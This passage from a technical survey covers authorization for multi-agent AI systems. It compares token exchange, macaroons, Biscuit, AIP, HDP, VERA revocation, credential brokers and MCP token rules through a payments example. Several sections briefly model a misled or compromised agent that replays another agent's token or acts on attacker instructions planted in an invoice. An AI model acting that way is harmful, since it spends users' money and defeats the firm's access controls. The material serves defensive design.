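The payments server may need to call another service, such as an internal ledger, to complete a payment. If it forwarded T, the ledger would have to reject it, because T works only with P's key and names the payments server as its audience. The payments server can instead exchange T for a token the ledger will accept. Jones and colleagues give an example in which a public-facing server exchanges the token it received for one that is valid at an internal service for one minute.

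The OAuth working group is developing transaction tokens for internal calls like this. A transaction token service inside the company takes the incoming access token and issues a transaction token for the internal call. McGuinness's draft proposes adding the same `act` claim to these tokens so they can record agents. In the draft's example, Alice authorises an AI agent to book a business trip, and the agent calls a travel company's booking tool. The tool exchanges the agent's access token for a transaction token and calls the company's inventory service. In the new token, Alice is still the subject, the tool becomes the current actor, and the agent moves to the nested entry.

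In the payments case, the token sent to the ledger would name Alice as the subject, the payments server as the current actor, and P and O as earlier actors. If the token contained a key, the key would be the payments server's, so P and R couldn't use a copy of the token. The ledger could identify the service calling it, but its only source of information about P and O would be the transaction token service. The token's audience and scope would limit what the payments server could do at the ledger, but including Alice's name wouldn't limit this by itself.

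### Asking the issuer every time

Every hand-off in this design needs a call to the login server. If O passes work to P, and P passes part of it to another agent, that agent can start only after two exchanges. Chhaya lists the resulting delay as a drawback but gives no measurements. If each call took a tenth of a second, a chain of four hand-offs would add 0.4 seconds, which is probably little compared with the time the language models take. The delay could become significant for an orchestrator that creates hundreds of short-lived subagents.

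An outage would be more serious. If the login server goes down, programs that already have tokens can normally continue until those expire, but O can't delegate to new subagents. Chhaya notes that the server would have to be much more reliable than one that handles only user logins. Agents without a steady network connection would face this problem routinely, and would need a way to extend the chain without the login server.

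In return, the login server can refuse a hand-off before any agent uses the authority. It can also apply a new rule without waiting for O to update its software. But it checks each exchange separately unless the firm makes it keep a running total. O could ask for ten copies of T, each with a limit of 500 euros per payment, and the tokens would not limit Alice's total spending for the session.

### Working with another organisation

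Suppose an outside bank runs the payments server and accepts only tokens from its own authorization server. The firm's login server can't issue T for the bank, so P needs two exchanges. McGuinness describes how the delegation could carry across:

1. The firm's login server issues a signed grant addressed to the bank's authorization server. It names Alice as the subject and P as the actor, and contains P's key.
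2. P presents the grant and proves that it holds the key.
3. The bank's authorization server checks that it trusts the firm to say who P is and that P acts for Alice. It then issues its own token with P's key in it.

The general method for carrying identity and authorization between organisations is further along than the actor profile. IESG's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (2026), a notice from the group that approves IETF standards, asked for final comments on the method by 11 May.

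Even with a standard message format, the bank still has to decide whom to trust. It needs an agreement with the firm about which agents may act for which customers, and it has to know which of its account holders the firm means by "alice". McGuinness acknowledges that these agreements make delegation harder between organisations than within one.

The bank also can't verify that the firm's login server checked whether G and P's credential belonged together, because the server's signature proves only that it issued the grant. If Alice later withdraws her approval at the firm, P can keep using the bank's token until it expires, unless the firm has a way to tell the bank to cancel it.

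## Can agents pass on narrower authority without asking the issuer?

O needs the login server for every hand-off because it can't edit a signed token. Some other tokens are built so that any holder can add restrictions but not remove them. With one of these, O could give P a narrower token even while the login server was down. Security engineers call this offline attenuation.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token made up of a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a signature. The server grants a request only if every caveat holds.

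The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short value. Anyone with the key can recompute the value, but the value doesn't reveal the key. A macaroon uses the output of one HMAC as the key for the next.

Suppose the login server and the payments server share a secret key, K. Alice's authority could reach P like this:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "job 1107")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "alice's account; view or create payments;
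               at most 2000 euros each; before 11:00")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "create payments only; at most 500 euros each;
               before 10:10")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "pay Brandt Paper 480 euros")
```

1. Alice approves the job. The login server computes s0 and s1, and gives O the job number, the first line of restrictions and s1.
2. O adds the second line, computes s2 and gives P the longer list with s2.
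3. P adds the third line just before it pays a bill, computes s3 and sends the full list with s3 to the payments server.

The payments server repeats the calculation, starting from K. If the result is s3, nobody has altered the list, and the server can check the payment against each restriction. The third step also gives the firm a permission for one exact bill. Without that step, the firm would need a new token from the login server for each bill.

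P can't get back to the 2,000-euro limit. If it deletes O's line and sends s2 with the shorter list, the server calculates s1, which doesn't match s2. P would need s1, which O never sent. Adding a caveat of "at most 5,000 euros" doesn't help either, because the payment would still have to meet the 500-euro limit.

*CAPMAS*, which uses macaroons to pass authority between agents, reports that narrowing a macaroon takes a thirtieth of the time of an OAuth token exchange, and that the design needs about half as many network calls overall. But services in this design still ask the issuer, a central identity server, to verify each macaroon, so if that server is down, O can delegate but P can't pay.

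The firm could avoid that call by giving K to every server that checks macaroons, but anyone with K can also make them. If the document archive had K, it could create a macaroon for payments. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that only the target service can verify a macaroon, and consider this a clear disadvantage compared with public-key designs.

Narrowing also depends on the first list of restrictions. *CAPMAS* compares the user's request with descriptions of the available permissions, picks the closest ones, and reports getting exactly the right set about 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, O could start with permissions the job doesn't need, or without one it does need and can't add. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), also notes that a model may choose the initial scope, while the cryptography only stops later hand-offs from widening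 it.

### Biscuit

A server can verify a Biscuit without being able to make one. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) announced the format's official release after two years of development. It replaces the shared key with a chain of public-key signatures:

1. The login server writes a first block with Alice's permissions and generates a fresh key pair. It signs the block and the fresh public key with its own private key, then gives O the token and the fresh private key.
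2. O writes a block of restrictions and generates another key pair. It signs the block and the new public key with the private key that came with the token. It gives P the longer token and the new private key, and destroys the old one.
3. P can add a block in the same way. It can also seal the token by replacing the last private key with a signature made with that key, after which nobody can add anything.

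The payments server needs only the login server's public key. It uses that key to check the first block, the public key in the first block to check the second, and so on. It also checks that the sender has the last private key, or that whoever sealed the token had it. If P cut off O's block, the token would end at a block whose private key O has destroyed, so P couldn't pass this last check.

The signatures prevent removal, but a separate rule stops a holder from adding rights. The first block contains facts about what the token permits, and later blocks contain checks that a request must pass. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit tutorial* explains that a new fact about basic rights would expand what the token permits, so Biscuit forbids such facts in later blocks. O can add a check limiting payments to 500 euros, but it can't add permission to read the payroll.

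*CAPMAS* rejected Biscuit because its signatures take more computation and its tokens are larger. These drawbacks might matter for agents that exchange very many messages, but they probably matter less to Alice's firm than letting the archive verify tokens without being able to make payments.

### A narrower token can still be a bearer token

If R copies P's macaroon or Biscuit, R can use the copy. The private key inside a Biscuit doesn't prevent this, because R copies the key along with the rest of the token. Hackage's *Auth Biscuit*, the documentation for one Biscuit library, describes a Biscuit as a bearer token that any holder can restrict.

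Narrowing limits the harm. If R finds the macaroon P sent for Brandt Paper's bill, it can at most pay Brandt Paper 480 euros again, and the payments server could prevent that by refusing a second payment for the same invoice. If R finds the macaroon O gave P, it can pay 500 euros to anybody until 10:10.

O could also tie the narrower token to P's key. Madden's slides *Macaroons* (2024) list the `cnf` field among the standard OAuth fields that can serve as caveats. O would add a caveat containing the thumbprint of P's key, and the payments server would require a fresh proof made with that key. R's copy would then fail, and O wouldn't need to contact the login server. Madden notes that macaroons have no standard, so the firm would have to make sure its payments server could process the caveat.

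This works for P, but the firm can't protect O's macaroon the same way. If the login server's caveats required O's key and O added one requiring P's, the payments server would require proof of both keys, because every caveat must hold. O can't replace its key with P's, because a macaroon holder can only add restrictions. So either O must use an unbound macaroon, which permits more than P's does, or the firm needs tokens that let O sign its authority over to P.

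Macaroons partly solve this with third-party caveats, which require a fresh proof from another service. The login server could add a caveat requiring a short-lived proof from an identity service, and that service could check which agent was asking. But then P would have to contact the identity service before it could pay, so the firm would have replaced one online dependency with another.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

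Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, a March preprint by one author, builds on Biscuit to record which agent handed authority to which. AIP stands for Agent Identity Protocol. It has two kinds of identity:

- A web identity, for agents that last, points to a document on the operator's internet domain. The document lists the agent's public keys.
- A key identity, for agents that may exist for only a few minutes, is the agent's public key itself. A server can verify signatures from such an agent without looking anything up.

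The protocol has two token formats. Compact tokens are ordinary signed tokens of about 356 bytes, used when one agent calls one tool. Chained tokens are Biscuits, used when work passes through several agents. A holder can't add blocks to a compact token, so if O started with one and then decided to delegate, it would have to ask the issuer for a new token.

A chained token for Alice's job might contain these blocks, simplified and with euros in place of the dollars that AIP uses:

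| Block | Signer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0, authority | the login server, for Alice | O may read invoices and create payments; budget 2,000 euros; at most 3 hand-offs; expires 11:00 |
| 1, delegation | O | from O to P; create payments only; budget 500 euros; expires 10:10; reason "pay November invoices" |
| 2, completion | P | finished; cost of the work; hash of the result |

Each delegation block must name both agents and give a reason for the hand-off. The server rejects any block that widens the tools, budget or expiry of the block before it. The completion block is optional. It contains only P's own account of its work, unless O or an outside party checks the account and also signs it.

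The budget gives less protection than it seems to, because it is a limit written into one token and the server doesn't add up what an agent spends. Prakash leaves that tally to the software that runs the agents.

AIP makes short-lived subagents much easier to create. O generates a key pair, uses the public key as the new subagent's identity and adds a delegation block that expires within minutes. It doesn't have to register the subagent or wait for another service to identify it. But O then knows the subagent's private key, so a signature can't prove which of them acted. The subagent could instead generate its own key pair and send O only the public key, which would keep the private key from O and still require no registration.

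### The tests

Prakash tried six types of attack, 100 times each, against AIP, ordinary signed tokens and a system with no authentication. AIP rejected all 600 attempts and the system without authentication accepted all of them.

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| An agent calls a tool outside its scope | Rejected | Rejected |
| An agent presents an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
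| The signature comes from the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Somebody alters a character in the token | Rejected | Rejected |
| An agent delegates more times than allowed | Rejected | Accepted |
| An agent delegates without giving a reason | Rejected | Accepted |

AIP's advantage comes entirely from the last two rows, which test fields that AIP defines and ordinary tokens don't have. The limit on hand-offs is useful, but the compulsory reason is a much weaker defence because a dishonest agent can write any reason it likes. The 100 repetitions add little, since a program that correctly rejects an expired token once will normally do so again.

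None of the attacks involves R presenting a valid, unexpired token that belongs to P. The wrong-key test concerns the key that signed the token, not the sender's key. Prakash acknowledges that the token alone doesn't prevent replay before it expires, and relies on TLS and nonces to prevent it. Ordinary TLS wouldn't stop R, because R can send its copy of the token over its own encrypted connection.

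A presenter check would close this gap. If P has a key identity, the last delegation block already contains P's public key, so the payments server could require a DPoP proof made with that key and covering a hash of the whole token.

The server would also have to accept a hand-off only if the agent making it signed it with its identity key. Otherwise, R could use the last private key, which is included in its copy of an unsealed Biscuit, to add a block that passes the task from P to R, then prove possession of its own key. Prakash specifies that each agent signs its delegation block with its own key, but none of the six attacks tests this rule. P could also seal the token before sending it, so that nobody could extend a copy taken from a log of the request.

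### What AIP costs

Prakash measured the overhead of chained tokens on one computer. Each block adds 340 to 380 bytes, and a server can verify a token with five hand-offs in less than a millisecond. Adding a chained token to a simple tool call raised the call's average time from 0.30 to 0.48 milliseconds.

In ten runs where one agent delegated to another, both using the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds of an average total of 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%, so the cryptography is very unlikely to slow P noticeably. These tests didn't involve servers in different places. If the payments server had to fetch a web identity from another company's domain, the fetch would probably take longer than the signature checks. Prakash lists comparing AIP with a working OAuth system as a next step.

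### A token with an optional presenter check

A September proposal from Accenture Labs, *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), includes the presenter check that AIP's tests lack. Each token names the agent that may use it, and a service can check that the presenter is that agent by asking it to sign a random string.

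The check is optional and, as described, could allow a relay attack. If P signs only a random string, R could request that string from the payments server, send it to P while posing as another service, and return P's signature to the server. P should therefore also sign the server's name and the details of the request, as the signer does in several schemes that bind ordinary tokens.

Subramanian and Sengupta illustrate their design with the example of planning a holiday. A user gives a coordinating agent, Atlas, a budget of $5,000. Atlas gives a flight agent permission to hold seats worth up to $1,500, but not to buy them. Once the user approves the whole plan, Atlas cancels the permissions to hold and issues new ones to buy, with more precise amounts. Alice's firm could likewise let P prepare November's payments first, then give it authority to send them once Alice has approved the list.

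The service has to confirm that each agent passed on no more than it received. This is harder than checking a macaroon, where the server applies every restriction. Here each token states its own permissions, so the service must decide whether holding a seat counts as part of planning a trip. Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that the answer depends on the field.

The proposal would keep the signing keys in a wallet, a separate program that signs for the agents, much like InterSAGE's kernel. It contains no measured tests of the wallet or the tokens.

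### A record that grants nothing

Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) is instead meant to let an investigator trace an agent's action back to a person's approval. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), a March preprint with an accompanying individual Internet-Draft, describes a signed record that would travel with Alice's job. The record contains her identity, a description of what she approved and a session number. Each agent that takes over the job adds an entry with its name and a summary of what it intends to do, and each new signature covers all the earlier entries.

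HDP doesn't enforce what Alice approved. If she authorised payments for November's invoices and P paid a stranger, the record could still pass every check. Dalugoda leaves the application to compare actions with the approval. The payments server would therefore need T, or something like it, as well as the record.

Even as a record, the first version has a weakness, because it uses the issuer's key for every signature. P's entry proves that the issuer recorded P's involvement, not that P took part. Anyone can check the record with the issuer's public key and the session number, but agents cannot safely add entries offline. Adding an entry requires the issuer's private key, so agents must either contact whoever holds that key or have copies of it, and R could use its copy to forge an entry for P. Dalugoda plans separate keys for each agent in the next version.

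HDP stops anyone from using a record in another session, which helps against an outsider who finds one later. R works in the same session as P, so this restriction wouldn't stop R from attaching P's record to its own request.

### Taking authority back

When O narrows a token by itself, the login server has no record of the new token. If Alice withdraws her approval at 10:02, the server can't simply look up P's token and cancel it.

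The easiest solution is to wait for the token to expire. Prakash recommends lifetimes of less than an hour, and AIP's current software doesn't enforce any other revocation. HDP records last 24 hours by default. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest lifetimes of around five minutes, after which an agent has to request a new token and the issuer can refuse. Five minutes is half of T's lifetime, but still long enough for many payments. Shorter lifetimes also require more calls to the issuer, which offline delegation was supposed to avoid.

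A revocation list works faster. Every block in a Biscuit token has a unique revocation identifier, according to the Rust library's documentation on Docs.rs. To cancel O's delegation to P, the firm would put the identifier of O's block on a list at the payments server. The server would then reject every token containing that block, including any that P had narrowed further and passed on. This suits offline delegation because nobody needs to know how many copies exist. However, Biscuit doesn't distribute the list, so the firm has to get it to every server that accepts the tokens.

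The payments server could instead ask the issuer whether a token has been cancelled. OAuth has a standard address where a client can ask the issuer to cancel a token, but the server still has to find out about the cancellation. If it checks with the issuer on every request, cancellation takes effect almost immediately, but each payment needs another network call. Subramanian and Sengupta think this is usually an acceptable trade-off. They also suggest checking each earlier token in the chain, which would let Alice stop all the agents by cancelling O's token, although the delay grows with the number of hand-offs.

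With macaroons, the agent can make this call instead of the server. Birgisson and colleagues suggest a third-party caveat that requires fresh proof from a revocation service. P would fetch a proof valid for perhaps a few seconds and send it with the payment. If Alice had withdrawn her approval, the service would refuse to give P a new proof.

### Cancelling one hand-off

When several agents share a subagent, cancelling a token or an agent can affect work it shouldn't. Suppose O has authorised P to pay from Alice's account, and so has U, an orchestrator for urgent bills. P has passed some of this authority to F, a foreign-payments agent at the bank. Alice then withdraws O's delegation to P but leaves U's in place.

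Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, an August preprint, argue that a system should cancel this one delegation and then work out who has lost all authority. They treat the agents as a graph, with an arrow for each delegation. If G is the graph and e is the arrow that Alice withdraws, the agents that should lose their authority are:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of all agents connected to an original source of authority by a chain of arrows. The formula gives the agents that were connected before the withdrawal but not after it.

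| Delegations in place | Alice withdraws | Agents that should lose authority |
|---|---|---|
| O to P, U to P, P to F | O to P | None, because U still authorises P |
| O to P, P to F | O to P | P and F |
| O to P, U to P, P to F | O to P and U to P | P and F |

Simpler methods get these cases wrong. In the first case, a system that cancels P and everyone below it would stop both P and F, although U still needs them. In the second, a system that tracks only the firm's own agents would stop P but leave F working at the bank. In the third, a system that checks the two withdrawals separately would stop nobody, because each withdrawal leaves the other path open. Liu and colleagues sampled 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random graphs and found that checking withdrawals separately left some agents with authority they should have lost in about 21% of the sets.

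VERA uses signatures so that a server can check the answer without a central authority. The operator of the delegating agent signs the delegation, and the operator of the receiving agent signs a list of all the delegations that agent has accepted. Somebody who wanted to cut off P therefore couldn't just leave U's delegation out of the evidence, because P's signed list would still include it.

The preprint's main test used 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, repeated 20 times each. VERA kept a shared agent working in all 320 withdrawals where that agent had another source of authority, while the method that cancels every agent below never did. Both results follow from how the methods work. The more informative finding is that 13 of the 25 combinations contained a shared agent, though Liu and colleagues set up these workflows themselves. A server took about 230 milliseconds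 to check the evidence for a graph of 1,000 agents, which it does when it receives a withdrawal, not on every payment.

Keeping P authorised is right only if Alice's reason for withdrawing concerns O. If a supplier's invoice has misled P, she will want to stop P completely, whatever U has authorised. Liu and colleagues accept that cancelling a whole agent suits cases such as a stolen key. Their formula also works only if either orchestrator's approval is enough, so a firm that required both would need a different rule.

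VERA doesn't deliver the withdrawal to the servers, so P can keep making payments until the withdrawal reaches the payments server. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the exposure by adding the delivery time to how long a server may use old information, then multiplying by the request rate. If the payments server refreshed its information every minute and a notice took 30 seconds to arrive, a program making one payment a second could make 90 more payments after Alice's withdrawal.

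## What can be bound when agents share an account, a key or a gateway?

Many outside services give each customer a single API key, and firms often share that key among all their agents. Suppose Alice's payments provider issued the firm one key that permits both reading invoices and making payments, and O, R and P all attach it to their requests.

R needs to read and P needs to pay, so the key has to permit both, and R can therefore make payments too. If the provider lets the firm set a limit of 500 euros per payment, the limit applies to the key, not to P specifically. The provider's log shows only that the firm's account made a payment. SC Media describes a log that records "agent-service-account called expenses-api", without the user whose expense report led to the call. If a supplier's invoice misleads P, the firm can stop P at the provider only by cancelling the key, which stops O and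 R too. The same problems arise when several agents share a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person.

Binding the key doesn't restore any of this. The provider could tie the key to the firm's network address or certificate, which would stop an outsider with a copy from using it. But O, R and P share both, so the provider would still accept the key from any of them. The firm could ask the provider to recognise a separate certificate for each agent, with its own permissions. Each agent would then effectively have its own credential, and the shared key would serve little purpose.

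### How common is sharing?

The available figures come from three surveys, and companies that sell identity software were involved in two of them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026). Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In February, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published another survey with Strata Identity, also an identity vendor, covering more than 285 professionals (Strata Identity, 2026). VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, surveyed 107 enterprises, according to AInauten's *The agent security gap*. The VentureBeat figures below come from a summary, *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026).

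| Survey | Sharing | Separate identities |
|---|---|---|
| Baron | 43% use shared service accounts for agents | 36% give an agent its own identity |
| Strata Identity | 35% use shared service accounts; 44% use static API keys | |
| VentureBeat | 69% have agents that share credentials | 32% give each agent its own identity |

The 43% and the 69% don't contradict each other, because the surveys asked different questions. Baron's respondents could choose several answers, and a firm that gives P its own identity may still let other agents share one. All three surveys support the claim that sharing is common, but they count organisations, so they can't show how many agents share a key.

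An agent with its own identity may still lack its own permissions. When Baron asked what usually determines an agent's access, 18% chose the agent's own permissions, while 23% chose the permissions of the person making the request. In the summary, Baron also says that 68% of organisations can't clearly distinguish human actions from those of agents, but the underlying result is weaker because the 68% includes everyone who didn't answer "very clearly".

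### How consent spreads through a gateway

Two agents can also share authority when neither has a copy of the key. Some firms put a gateway between their agents and outside services, a program that keeps the connections and forwards the agents' calls. Inckot, in *Who's Driving?*, a talk by an engineer at the gateway company Runlayer, outlines how one agent can inherit another's consent there. If an outside bank ran Alice's payments server, it could happen like this:

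1. The bank registers the gateway as a single client, "firm-gateway".
2. P registers with the gateway and asks to connect to the payments server. The gateway sends Alice to the bank's login page.
3. Alice approves. The bank records her approval of firm-gateway and gives the gateway a token.
4. R registers with the gateway and asks for the same connection. The gateway sends the bank another request, again as firm-gateway.
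5. The bank finds Alice's earlier approval and issues a token without asking her. The gateway connects R.

The bank's records are accurate, since Alice did approve firm-gateway. Binding the tokens wouldn't help, because the bank would bind both to the gateway's key, and the gateway can use that key whichever agent it is serving. If the gateway lets any program register over the network, an outsider could take R's place. The outsider could send Alice a link that starts step 4 for the outsider's own agent, and she would never see an approval page.

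The gateway can fix this by asking Alice itself before it contacts the bank for R. It shows her a page that names R and the payments server, and records her answer for that combination of user, agent and service, so her approval of P doesn't cover R.

This works only if the gateway can tell the agents apart, for example by requiring each to sign with its own key. Somebody also has to verify the names that agents register under. If the gateway stores her answer in a browser cookie, the cookie has to specify the agent. Inckot lists separate consent and avoiding cookie reuse as good practice. The gateway should also check the record on every call, and R must have no other route to the bank.

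The bank can't verify any of this because its only record is still the one for firm-gateway. If Alice withdraws her approval at the bank, she disconnects every agent that uses the gateway for her account. To disconnect only R, she has to do it at the gateway.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker extends this arrangement to shared keys. It keeps the company key and gives each agent a separate identity to use with the broker. To make a payment, P proves its identity to the broker, which checks the firm's rules and makes the call with the company key. If R requests the same payment, the broker refuses. Because the firm controls the broker, it can bind P's access there even if the provider doesn't support DPoP.

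Some brokers instead give the agent a short-lived credential and let it call the provider directly. This reduces traffic through the broker, but the provider has to support such credentials. If the provider doesn't check who presents the credential, it is a bearer token, and any agent that obtains it can use it until it expires.

Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes a proposal of this kind, the Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A), an early individual Internet-Draft. One part of CB4A, which has no access to credentials, decides whether to grant a request. The other part issues credentials only after receiving a signed approval. An agent identifies itself with a SPIFFE certificate and describes its task. If the broker approves, the agent gets a token that is bound to its key and might last 60 seconds. The broker approves low-risk requests automatically and asks a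 person about the others.

In Hartman's example, an agent that monitors cloud servers needs access to four services. If an attacker compromises it after its first request, the attacker gets a token that allows reading server metrics and expires within a minute, instead of long-lived credentials for all four services. This limits the damage from a copied token, but an agent following an attacker's instructions can keep asking the broker for more tokens, and the broker will grant any request that looks routine. To catch this, CB4A compares requests with the agent's usual behaviour and plants decoy credentials that no agent has a legitimate reason to use.

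Hartman also argues that compromising one half of the broker doesn't give an attacker the powers of the other. This seems too optimistic. An attacker who controlled the deciding half could approve requests from their own agent, and one who controlled the issuing half could use its credentials without approval.

### MiniScope

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built and tested a broker that makes the calls itself. A user, an agent and MiniScope interact as follows:

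1. The agent sends MiniScope a plan listing the tool calls it wants to make.
2. MiniScope works out the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan. It asks the user to approve any new ones, either once, for the session or permanently.
3. The agent receives a session token that only MiniScope accepts.
4. The agent sends its calls to MiniScope with the session token. MiniScope checks each call against the session's permissions, replaces the session token with the user's real credential, and forwards the call.

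Finding the smallest set takes some work because OAuth scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, more than one scope permits 24 of the 37 available operations. MiniScope treats the choice as an optimisation problem:

```
minimise    the sum of cost(v) * x(v) over all scopes v
such that   the chosen scopes cover every call in the plan
```

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v permits. Suppose the payments provider offers a scope for reading invoices with 4 operations, one for creating payments with 2, and one for full access with 30. For a plan to read a bill and pay it, MiniScope would choose the first two scopes because together they permit 6 operations, while full access permits 30.

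More than one set may reach the minimum. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. If two sets reach the same minimum but permit different things, the calculation doesn't determine which is safer.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with the permissions of ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, but a language model wrote the requests. Tasks took 1–6% longer with MiniScope. The researchers also used it to examine the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. For instance, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that permitted 50 operations, when scopes permitting 32 would have been enough.

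MiniScope doesn't yet solve Alice's problem, because Zhu and colleagues designed it for a single agent and left multi-agent systems for later work. Permissions belong to a session, so if O, R and P share a session, R can make payments. The firm could give each agent its own session and limit R's to reading invoices. But the session token, as described, is another bearer token, so R could use a copy of P's token to pay through MiniScope, though not directly at the provider. The firm could prevent this by requiring P to send MiniScope a DPoP proof with each call.

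The approvals may also burden users. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real users may approve overly broad requests.

### SUDP

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, an April preprint, propose a broker that needs a signed approval before it can use a stored credential. They call the broker a custodian. With the company key in the custodian, a payment would work like this:

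1. P prepares its normal request to the provider, but puts a reference where the company key would go.
2. The custodian converts the request into a standard description, o, which covers every detail that affects what the payment does. It sends o and a fresh random value, r, to Alice's phone.
3. The phone shows Alice the payment, say 480 euros to Brandt Paper. If she approves, her passkey signs the value β below and also produces a key that can unlock the custodian's stored credentials.
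4. The phone sends the signature and the unlocking key to the custodian over an encrypted channel.
5. The custodian checks that r is unused and verifies the signature. It then unlocks the company key, makes the payment and returns the result to P.

```
β = H(label || r || H(o))
```

H is a hash function, and the double bars join pieces of data. If R changed the payee after Alice approved, the custodian would calculate a different β and the signature check would fail. Nobody can reuse the approval for a second payment either, because the custodian accepts r only once.

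The unlocking key gives SUDP an advantage over an ordinary broker. The custodian normally stores its credentials in a form it can't decrypt without Alice's passkey, so somebody who copies its disk can't use them. Alice can also approve all of November's bills with one signature, because a signature can cover an ordered list of operations.

SUDP ties the company key to an operation that Alice approved, but not necessarily to P. The signed description names the custodian as the party that may use the approval, but has no required field for the agent that asked. This hardly matters for a single payment of 480 euros, since Alice approved that exact payment whoever proposed it. It matters more for standing approvals, which Yu and colleagues suggest for routine tasks such as reading an inbox. R could use one meant for P unless the custodian separately checked which agent was asking.

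A call through the custodian took an average of 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The test used a software imitation of a passkey and left out the time a person needs to read and approve a request, which would usually be far longer. Yu and colleagues provide written proofs that SUDP meets six of their seven security requirements under stated assumptions, but leave machine-checked analysis for later.

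SUDP alone doesn't meet the requirement to protect credentials from somebody who can read the custodian's memory while it is working. Each approved operation decrypts everything in the protected store, so an attacker inside the custodian at that moment could take all the credentials Alice keeps there, not just the one for the payment. Yu and colleagues recommend running the custodian in protected hardware.

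### A commercial vault

Runlayer sells a gateway that ties stored credentials to both an agent and a user. In Inckot's account, Alice first logs in to the payments server through her own OAuth session. She can then grant P permission to use that session there. The grant applies only to the combination of Alice, P and the payments server, so R can't use her session. A copy of P with its own identity, working for her colleague Bob, would need another grant to use it.

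When P acts for Alice, Runlayer allows a call only if the rules for P and the rules for Alice both permit it. P therefore can't use Alice's permissions to do something the firm has denied to P, or use its own permissions to do something Alice isn't allowed to do. Before each call, the gateway also checks that the delegation is still active, so a withdrawal takes effect on P's next request.

Runlayer also lets firms share a grant across the whole organisation. This is convenient for a common account, but it may weaken attribution, because the outside service could record many people's work under one login. Inckot's talk describes the company's own product and includes no tests or measurements, so it shows what Runlayer intends the gateway to do but not how well it works.

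### What the firm has to trust

A broker lets the firm limit, log and revoke each agent's access separately, but the provider still sees one caller. If R makes so many requests that the provider suspends the company key, P can't pay either. To trace a disputed payment, the firm has to match the provider's log with the broker's, which is much easier if the broker attaches a reference number to each call. The provider has to rely on the firm to say which agent was responsible.

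The broker also has to be the only way to use the key. Zhou and Zhang list this among the conditions that MiniScope and SUDP depend on. If the company key was in the invoice assistant's settings before the firm installed a broker, R may still find a copy there. The firm should replace the key when it installs the broker and give the new one only to the broker.

An attacker who takes over the broker may gain the authority of every agent it serves. Hartman cites LiteLLM, a gateway that routes requests to AI model providers and can hold keys for dozens of them. Attackers compromised it in March 2026 and took cloud credentials, model API keys and database passwords, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. LiteLLM differs from the designs above, but its compromise shows what an attacker can gain when a firm keeps many long-lived credentials in one place. SUDP reduces this risk by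 keeping credentials locked between uses. A standing approval weakens that protection because the custodian would have to keep the unlocking key until the approval expires.

### Brokers and separate accounts

The firm could instead open a separate account for each agent at each provider. The options compare as follows:

| | One company key | Company key behind a broker | Separate accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
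| Who enforces P's limits | Nobody outside the agents' own program | The broker | The provider |
| What the provider's log shows | The firm | The firm | The agent |
| How the firm stops only P | It can't do so at the provider | It removes P's access at the broker | It cancels P's account |
| What an attacker can use after taking over P | Everything the key permits | Whatever the broker allows P | Whatever the provider allows P |
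| What one central failure can do | A leaked key exposes every agent's access | A broker outage stops every agent, and a compromise exposes all its credentials | There is no shared broker to fail |

Separate accounts are better for audit because the provider keeps its own record of which agent acted. They also contain failures better, provided the firm doesn't store all the credentials together. Their main drawback is that they take more work. In Baron's survey, 40% of respondents said that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent took up to three days, 27% said it took longer, and the rest didn't know. A firm with ten agents that each use five services would need 50 accounts. With a broker, it would need five outside credentials and ten agent identities, but it would still have to decide which agent may use which credential.

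For Alice's firm, a separate account for P at the payments provider is probably worth the effort, because mistakes there cost money and the firm may need the provider's log to settle a dispute. A broker makes more sense for services that issue only one key, or for subagents that exist for a few seconds. The firm can also combine the two by keeping the credential for P's account in a broker. The provider can then distinguish P from the firm's other agents, and P never holds the credential, so it can't paste it into a report where R could find it.

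## What do agent protocols and platforms require today?

Alice's firm could set up all these protections on its own servers, but its agents also call servers that other companies run. Those companies will mostly implement what the common protocols and platforms require. P would probably reach the payments server through MCP, and O might send P its task through A2A. As of late 2026, neither protocol requires the recipient of a token to check which agent is presenting it.

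### What MCP requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the rules for access tokens in the current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026. Authorization is optional, but a server that uses it over the web should follow these rules. A server that runs on the agent's own machine and communicates with it through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from the environment, where R might find them if it runs in the same program as P.

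The rules tie a token firmly to a server:

1. When a client asks for a token, it must name the MCP server where it will use the token.
2. The client must send the token with every request, in a header labelled "Bearer".
3. The server must check that the token was issued for it.
4. The server must not accept or pass on any other token.

The first rule applies even if the login server ignores the name. In that case the token may have no audience field, and the MCP server has to find another way to confirm that the token was meant for it.

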